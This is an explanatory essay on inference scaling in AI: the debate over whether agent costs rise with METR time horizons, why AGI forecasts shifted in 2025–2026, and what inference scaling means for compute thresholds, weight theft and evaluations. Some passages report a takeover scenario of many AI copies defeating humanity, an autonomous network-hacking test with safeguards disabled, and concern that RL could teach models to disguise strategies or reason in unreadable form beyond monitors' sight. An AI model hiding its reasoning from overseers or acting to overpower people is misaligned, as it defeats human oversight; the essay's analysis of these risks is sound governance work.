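Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon for AI agents, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon had grown exponentially for years, and Ord asked whether the cost of reaching it had grown even faster. If both triple, an agent costs the same as before for each hour of human work it replaces. If the cost grows more than the horizon, agents are becoming less competitive with people, and METR's trend shows what AI can do before anyone can afford to use it.

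METR had published a chart of how each model's time horizon grew with the money it could spend per task. The curves rose and then flattened. In December 2025 Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used them to calculate

hourly cost = budget per task ÷ time horizon at that budget

For each model he found the point where this cost was lowest, and a "saturation point" near the start of the plateau, where 10% more money bought only a 1% longer horizon. The lowest cost was $40 an hour for o3 and 40 cents an hour for Grok 4, compared with at least $120 an hour for a human engineer. Hourly costs were far higher near the models' limits, at $13 for Grok 4 at the start of its final plateau, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

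Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and inferred that practical use of agents would lag further and further behind METR's trend. He wanted a larger sample of models. He also found OpenAI's models strangely expensive, and warned that their prices, which METR had estimated from o1's, might be several times too high.

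Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Ord had conflated two kinds of rising cost. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* (2026), he pointed out that an eight-hour job takes more tokens than a one-hour job, just as a person would charge more for it. Agents get closer to being uneconomic only if their cost rises as a share of what a person would charge for the same job. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 had come without such a rise, but his charts used made-up data to illustrate the idea.

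Anders Cairns Woodruff replied to Ord in 2026 with data from METR's records of individual tasks. For each model, Woodruff took the successful attempts on tasks about as long as its time horizon and divided the AI's cost by the human cost. Current leading models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour, and the share had not risen as horizons lengthened.

Woodruff's main objection is that Ord's method divides a budget by a time horizon when the two belong to different tasks. The same budget limit applies to every task, and many tasks cost far less. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of all lengths, so successes on very long tasks also raise it. To reach its full horizon, a model needs a budget large enough for those long tasks. Suppose a model always costs $2 per hour of human work, so a four-hour task costs $8. If the model must succeed on some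 four-hour tasks to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours, Ord's method divides $8 by 1.6 and gets $5 an hour instead of $2.

Woodruff gives GPT-5 as a real example. It completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method gives it a time horizon in that range only with a budget of $10 or more. Across models, Woodruff found that the method overstated the median hourly cost of successful work by a factor of 9 to 64. Because this error varies so much between models, it can also create a trend where none exists.

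Different price assumptions probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Ord's figure of $120 an hour for GPT-5 implies a budget of about $240 for a two-hour horizon, while in Woodruff's data about $10 was enough. METR's chart had priced GPT-5 and o3 as if they were o1, which was much more expensive, and Ord's upward trend relied heavily on those two models.

Woodruff's 3% figure leaves out failures. Models probably succeed on the long tasks that happen to be cheap for them, so the figure may describe an unusually easy group of tasks. Woodruff acknowledged this and repeated the analysis with failures included. Costs went up for o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but the overall trend still did not rise. Even if a model failed half the time and each failure cost five times as much as a success, the total cost per success would be only 18% of the human price.

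Woodruff also ran a test that avoids most of the selection problem. He set a spending limit for each task and counted any success that cost more as a failure. If higher spending were driving METR's trend, a strict limit should slow it. With limits between a quarter and one thirty-second of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no limit. The strictest limits excluded some models, leaving fewer data points, but this is better evidence than Ord's chart, and it counts strongly against the claim that rising costs relative to people drove the trend. Ord commented on a draft of Woodruff's reply, and he had already conceded part of the case when he warned about OpenAI's prices.

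The 3% figure does not mean that an employer could save 97%. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) cites METR's rule of thumb that models never succeed on about a third of the tasks at their time horizon, however often they try. People would still have to identify the failed attempts and do those tasks themselves. METR's human workers were also new to the software they worked on. Wiblin thought that an experienced employee might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, which would raise the AI's cost from 3% to 30% of the human's.

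### Why forecasts lengthened and then shortened

During 2025, Metaculus's forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. This delay was larger than the change that had followed o3. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, tried to explain the delay in an episode recorded on 29 January 2026.

Some of his reasons came largely from Ord's essays: the large share of the gains that depended on longer thinking, the poor returns to RL, and the high hourly cost of some agents. Wiblin added that the world did not have enough chips to multiply thinking time again for ordinary use. The reasons drawn from Ord are not independent evidence for Ord's view, and Woodruff's reply has since weakened the one about agents' costs.

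His other reasons did not depend on the cost of inference. People had hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models good at messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly had not. Models still did not learn on the job as a new employee does, and impressive demonstrations were leading only slowly to changes in workplaces. Automating software engineering might do little to speed up AI research if other parts of the work became the bottleneck. *AI 2027*, a popular scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, had added one to two years to its timelines after correcting its model, which had left out the fact that improvements become harder to find as AI advances.

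Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the delay in Metaculus's forecast. Wiblin was not confident in the argument from diminishing returns, because AI companies had so far found something new to scale each time the gains from an older method ran out.

Opinion had already begun to turn before Wiblin published his first episode. In July 2026 he recorded a sequel in which he called the first episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had convinced many programmers that agents could handle substantial projects. METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every seven months until mid-2024, was now doubling about every four months. Epoch's index of about 40 benchmarks had risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, although other ways of analysing the data show less acceleration. One of the seven pieces of evidence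 Wiblin discussed was that inference scaling had mattered less than people believed, and he listed Woodruff's analysis among his sources.

The slowdown that You had thought possible within about a year had therefore not appeared by July 2026. This does not show that You was wrong about compute, since the leading companies do not publish how much compute they use for RL. Ord forecast appreciable slowing for 2027 and later, so the 2026 results do not test his forecast.

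Early in 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI had repeatedly beaten his expectations, and he expected developers to increase training compute substantially in 2026, mostly for pre-training.

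Inference also contributed to Greenblatt's change of mind, but in the opposite direction from Ord's argument, because higher spending on it brings useful automation closer for some kinds of work. On large software projects where tests are cheap to run, an agent can write the tests and then revise its work until it passes. Greenblatt estimated that, with a budget equal to the human cost, models could complete half of such projects at lengths somewhere between a month and several years of human work, provided the projects needed few new ideas. He had expected about a fourfold gap between these tasks and METR's, and now thought it was around twentyfold.

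He shared Ord's concern to some extent. He had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, partly because some of the progress in 2025 had come from agents costing more relative to people. He still thought this was moderately true, but other factors now seemed more important to him.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also shortened its timelines. It forecasts when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The first reason listed is a switch to a newer version of METR's time-horizon data, so part of the change came from better measurement.

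The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an AI must be to reach this milestone, so the dispute over costs is relevant to the forecast. If longer horizons required ever higher spending relative to wages, a company might have an Automated Coder well before it could afford to replace its engineers with one. Woodruff's results make such a delay less likely. The group's next revision, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its timelines slightly further and expressed somewhat more confidence in them.

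## What inference scaling changes for regulation and oversight

Some laws regulate AI models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. A developer could stay below that threshold and still get better results by using more computing power each time the model runs. Ord examined this problem and several related ones in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), which he revised for the Centre for the Governance of AI as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025).

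Ord's argument depends on where developers use the extra inference compute. They can use it in deployment, to run the finished model for users, or in training, where one model's long, compute-intensive reasoning is used to train the next. Ord expected that using it in deployment would slow the spread of powerful AI, and that using it in training might speed up progress and hide that progress from outsiders.

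### Fewer copies at a higher price

A developer who has just trained a model can use the same chips to run it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that those chips could run millions of copies. Ord pointed out that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so the model has less impact in its first days. The extra inference also makes each use more expensive, so the first AI to match people at a job might cost more than human wages for a while. Safety researchers could then study it, and political leaders could see it demonstrated, before it transformed the economy.

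Kidd had made a similar point in January 2025 in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. Some writers feared a "deployment overhang", in which a developer trains a model at great expense and can then run large numbers of copies cheaply. Holden Karnofsky had described a scenario in which a developer runs several hundred million copies of the first human-level AI for about a year each, and the copies defeat humanity through speed and coordination. Kidd found this scenario much less plausible if each task cost about $3,000, as o3's did. A commenter replied that a leading company could still run many very fast AIs by moving its chips from development to deployment.

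Falling prices have weakened this protection. At the yearly rate of decline Denain estimated, a 100-fold cost penalty disappears in two to three years, and Woodruff's data on agents' costs show no sign of the expensive early period.

Ord also expected access to become less equal, because users with more money can buy longer reasoning. OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference. Ord contrasted this with Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money buys a better Coke.

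Governments might also lose some control over infrastructure. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but a company can spread inference over many sites. Regulators would then learn less by watching the largest data centres. In October, Ord added that chip export controls and know-your-customer rules for computing providers would probably become less effective.

### Theft and the cost of misuse

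A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Ord argued that stolen or openly published weights matter less when most of the expense lies in running the model. His rough formula for a model's lifetime compute, leaving out the later training stages, is

total compute ≈ ND + dNI

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of times people use the model, and I the number of tokens it writes each time. For a model like GPT-4, Ord took N as 10¹², D as 10¹³ and I as 1,000. Training (ND) and use (dNI) then need equal compute after 10 billion uses. If the model writes 100 times as much, they are equal after only 100 million. A thief avoids the training cost but not the running cost, and so saves relatively little by stealing a model for large-scale use.

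The formula gives a different result for a thief who wants the model for a single harmful task. The model could write 10 trillion tokens before running it used as much compute as the thief had saved by not training it. Ord had not drawn this conclusion in his February paper. In October he warned that inference scaling could increase some risks of misuse, such as finding information needed for chemical or biological weapons, because more models could perform well enough on a few tasks. He now wrote that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the importance of securing weights.

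Kidd wrote in January that models relying on inference can be smaller, which makes them easier to copy out of a data centre. But he thought terrorist groups would struggle to afford enough output, or the hardware to produce it.

A government test in late 2026 gives little support to the hope that cost will limit misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts and that the quickest run cost about $50. The network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the result does not show what a customer could do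 with the public version. The missing safeguards matter less if the model is stolen, because a thief could try to remove them. However, the $168 does not reflect the difficulty of obtaining the weights and the chips to run them on. At least in hacking, those obstacles, along with safeguards and active defenders, now matter more than the cost of inference.

### Can inference carry a model past a legal line?

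The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for "frontier models" at 10²⁶. Ord wrote that inference scaling could make such thresholds less effective. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if given 10,000 times more inference.

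The result depends on how much training compute a tenfold increase in inference can replace. Estimates from earlier studies range from roughly 3x to 10x. Ord's February rule of thumb was 5x, slightly less than his own example implies. He later treated 1,000x more inference as equal to 100x more training, or about 4.6x for each tenfold increase.

| Training compute replaced by 10x more inference | Equivalent of a 10²⁴ model with 10,000x more inference | Extra inference needed to match a 10²⁶ model |
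|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (low end of earlier studies) | 1 × 10²⁶ | 10,000x |
| 4.6x (Ord's later rate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000x |
| 5x (Ord's rule of thumb) | 6 × 10²⁶ | 720x |
| 5.6x (implied by Ord's example) | 1 × 10²⁷ | 460x |
| 10x (high end) | 1 × 10²⁸ | 100x |

Ord's later rate halves the result in his example, but the model still ends up well above California's threshold. Only the lowest rate brings the model down to the threshold.

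A bigger uncertainty is whether the gains continue through four tenfold increases. Ord acknowledged that gains often level off after a few such increases, and that a model like GPT-4 might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. He thought developers were quickly overcoming this limit, because OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But those are different models, so the comparison does not show that either could use 10,000 times its own normal amount. On ARC-AGI-1, o3's own score rose only slowly with extra compute. Ord's example is best read as a possibility for a few tasks, especially those where a program can pick the right answer from many attempts.

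Legal definitions of training compute close part of the gap. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning and RL. Ord's figure for Grok 4's later training stages alone is about 10²⁶ FLOP. However, teaching a model to reason can take far less compute. Josh You estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek's R1, and adding that much to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would leave it below both thresholds.

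So far, the EU's threshold has had the opposite problem: it covers too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The think tank interface counted about 33 models above the threshold. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters warned that there could be hundreds within a few years and urged the European Commission to consider raising the threshold. Raising it would make Ord's problem worse. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained with 10²⁵ would fall outside the presumption, and at Ord's later rate it would need only about 32 times more inference to match a model at the threshold.

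Ord's view became more moderate. In February he wrote that rapid scaling of inference in deployment would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. By October he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" this approach, and he recommended adjusting the thresholds but not necessarily abandoning them. He reasoned that models with a lot of training compute also benefit from inference, so the most capable ones will probably still be above the thresholds. The October view is more convincing because a threshold can still identify most of the models that need close attention, even though being below it does not show that a model is safe.

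### Using inference to train the next model

Ord thought inference during training could matter more than inference during deployment, because of a method called iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind used this method to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go.

AlphaGo Zero began with an untrained neural network, designed to predict good moves and the likely winner from a Go position. Two copies then played 25,000 games against each other, each using a search program that called the network thousands of times to look ahead. This amplification step made the network play better by using more inference. In the distillation step, DeepMind trained the network to predict, without searching, the moves favoured by the search and the results of the games. The improved network then guided a new round of searches. Ord calculates that DeepMind repeated this cycle about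 1,160 times.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Distillation had therefore given the network much of the benefit of search without the need to run it. But search still added more than 2,000 points, so playing far above human level required extra inference.

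A language-model developer could try the same thing by letting a model reason at length, training a new model to give equally good answers without the reasoning, and then repeating both steps. Ord thought this might shorten the time to AGI and called it arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. He also thought it could fail if the gains levelled off early, or if each round needed a bigger model or took too long. In October he added that no laboratory had yet been seen to use the method successfully on language models.

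A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, just as it can determine who won a game of Go. Most work has no such clear result, and several commenters on Kidd's post asked how a developer would check answers outside these fields. Without a reliable check, the developer may train a model on its own wrong answers.

The independent writer Gwern, in another comment on Kidd's post, argued that much of the point of models like o1 was to produce training data. Each problem o1 solves can become a training example for o3 once the developer removes the dead ends from the reasoning. Gwern compared search during use to "a stimulant drug that juices your score immediately, but asymptotes hard", meaning its gains soon level off. The developer must then train a better model, using data the searches have already produced. On this view, developers would still train each new model for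 months in huge data centres, and users would run it with little search.

Gwern also drew the opposite conclusion from Kidd's argument about cost. If a model costs 1,000 times too much to run, its developer has a reason to keep it private and continue training until it has a better model that costs less. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro. Commenters suggested that releases bring in feedback, investment and new problems to train on. OpenAI has continued to release reasoning models, which counts against the idea that developers would mostly stop selling them. Prices have fallen rapidly, partly because of distillation, which fits Gwern's account better.

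### Models that outsiders cannot see

Ord worried that a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. Inference compute used during training counts towards the EU AI Act's threshold, but he noted that the Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. Until then, regulators could not tell whether progress was accelerating and the public could not try the model, so its eventual release would come as a greater shock.

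In two cases in 2026, outsiders learned about powerful models before their general release. In April, the AI Security Institute published a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's earlier network simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's own safety rules. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

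These cases show that a developer's best model can be well ahead of what the public can use, as Ord expected. They also show that developers sometimes disclose such models. But the companies chose what to disclose and when, and outsiders cannot tell how many models remain undisclosed.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Kidd hoped that inference scaling would make AI easier to supervise. If a model does more of its thinking in a written chain of thought, people or other AI systems can read it and look for signs of dangerous plans. He knew that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, but thought developers could make it more accurate. He was more worried about methods such as Meta's Coconut, which let a model reason in internal numbers instead of words. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, so outsiders might not notice if the company switched to such a method.

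He at first expected RL to help too, because he thought it would reward sound reasoning steps as well as correct answers. He later withdrew this, citing a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, and concluded that more RL on chains of thought would be bad for safety. One objection in the discussion was that much of the training rewards the final answer, which encourages a model to find strategies its developers may not recognise. Also rewarding steps that look acceptable encourages it to disguise those strategies. Another commenter warned that pressure to cut costs could lead models to reason in shorthand that people cannot read. Newer models do need fewer tokens for the same results, so this conflict between cost and readability deserves attention, though shorter reasoning is not necessarily harder to follow.

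### Remedies and current rules

Ord's most practical proposal was to test models with large inference budgets. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already moves in this direction. Its signatories agree that risk assessments should consider the computing resources available when a model runs, and it lists inference compute among the possible triggers for additional tests. Its safety chapter also lists adjusting inference compute as a way to bring out a model's full abilities. Testers must be able to bring out at least as much of a model's ability as relevant misusers could, and they need enough compute for long and repeated runs. Independent evaluators should also get access to chains of thought where these exist.

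The Code sets no minimum budget, and practice varies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records flexible token limits in some hacking tests and results based on five attempts in some tests of weapons-related knowledge. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the AI Security Institute based a February 2026 estimate of hacking ability on a limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI had let o3 use 57 million tokens on a single ARC puzzle. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare, but the results can understate what an attacker could do by running a model for longer. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing results at several budgets, as Ord asked developers to do for benchmarks.

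Regulators could also base thresholds on capabilities. The Code requires companies to define measurable levels of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. These levels apply only to models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, so training compute is still the initial filter. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold because of its capabilities, but Ord noted that SB 53 would not allow a similar change. One lasting advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

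Ord also proposes requiring companies to disclose what their internal models can do and how they plan to improve them. The Code partly requires this. Companies that sign it must assess risks during development and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. They send these estimates to the EU's AI Office. A full assessment of a model is due only before it goes on the market, so a company could use a powerful model internally for some time before completing one.

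Ord also saw a case for regulating companies instead of individual models, since a company's duties would then cover its hidden and distilled models too. SB 53 partly takes this approach. It applies to developers and uses both their revenue and their training compute to decide which of them have the most duties. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a frontier model as well as deploying it, so a company cannot avoid the definition merely by delaying a release. But the law defines a frontier model by training compute and does not count the inference that customers use.

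The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, lists inference scaling as one of the ways developers improved their models over the previous year.
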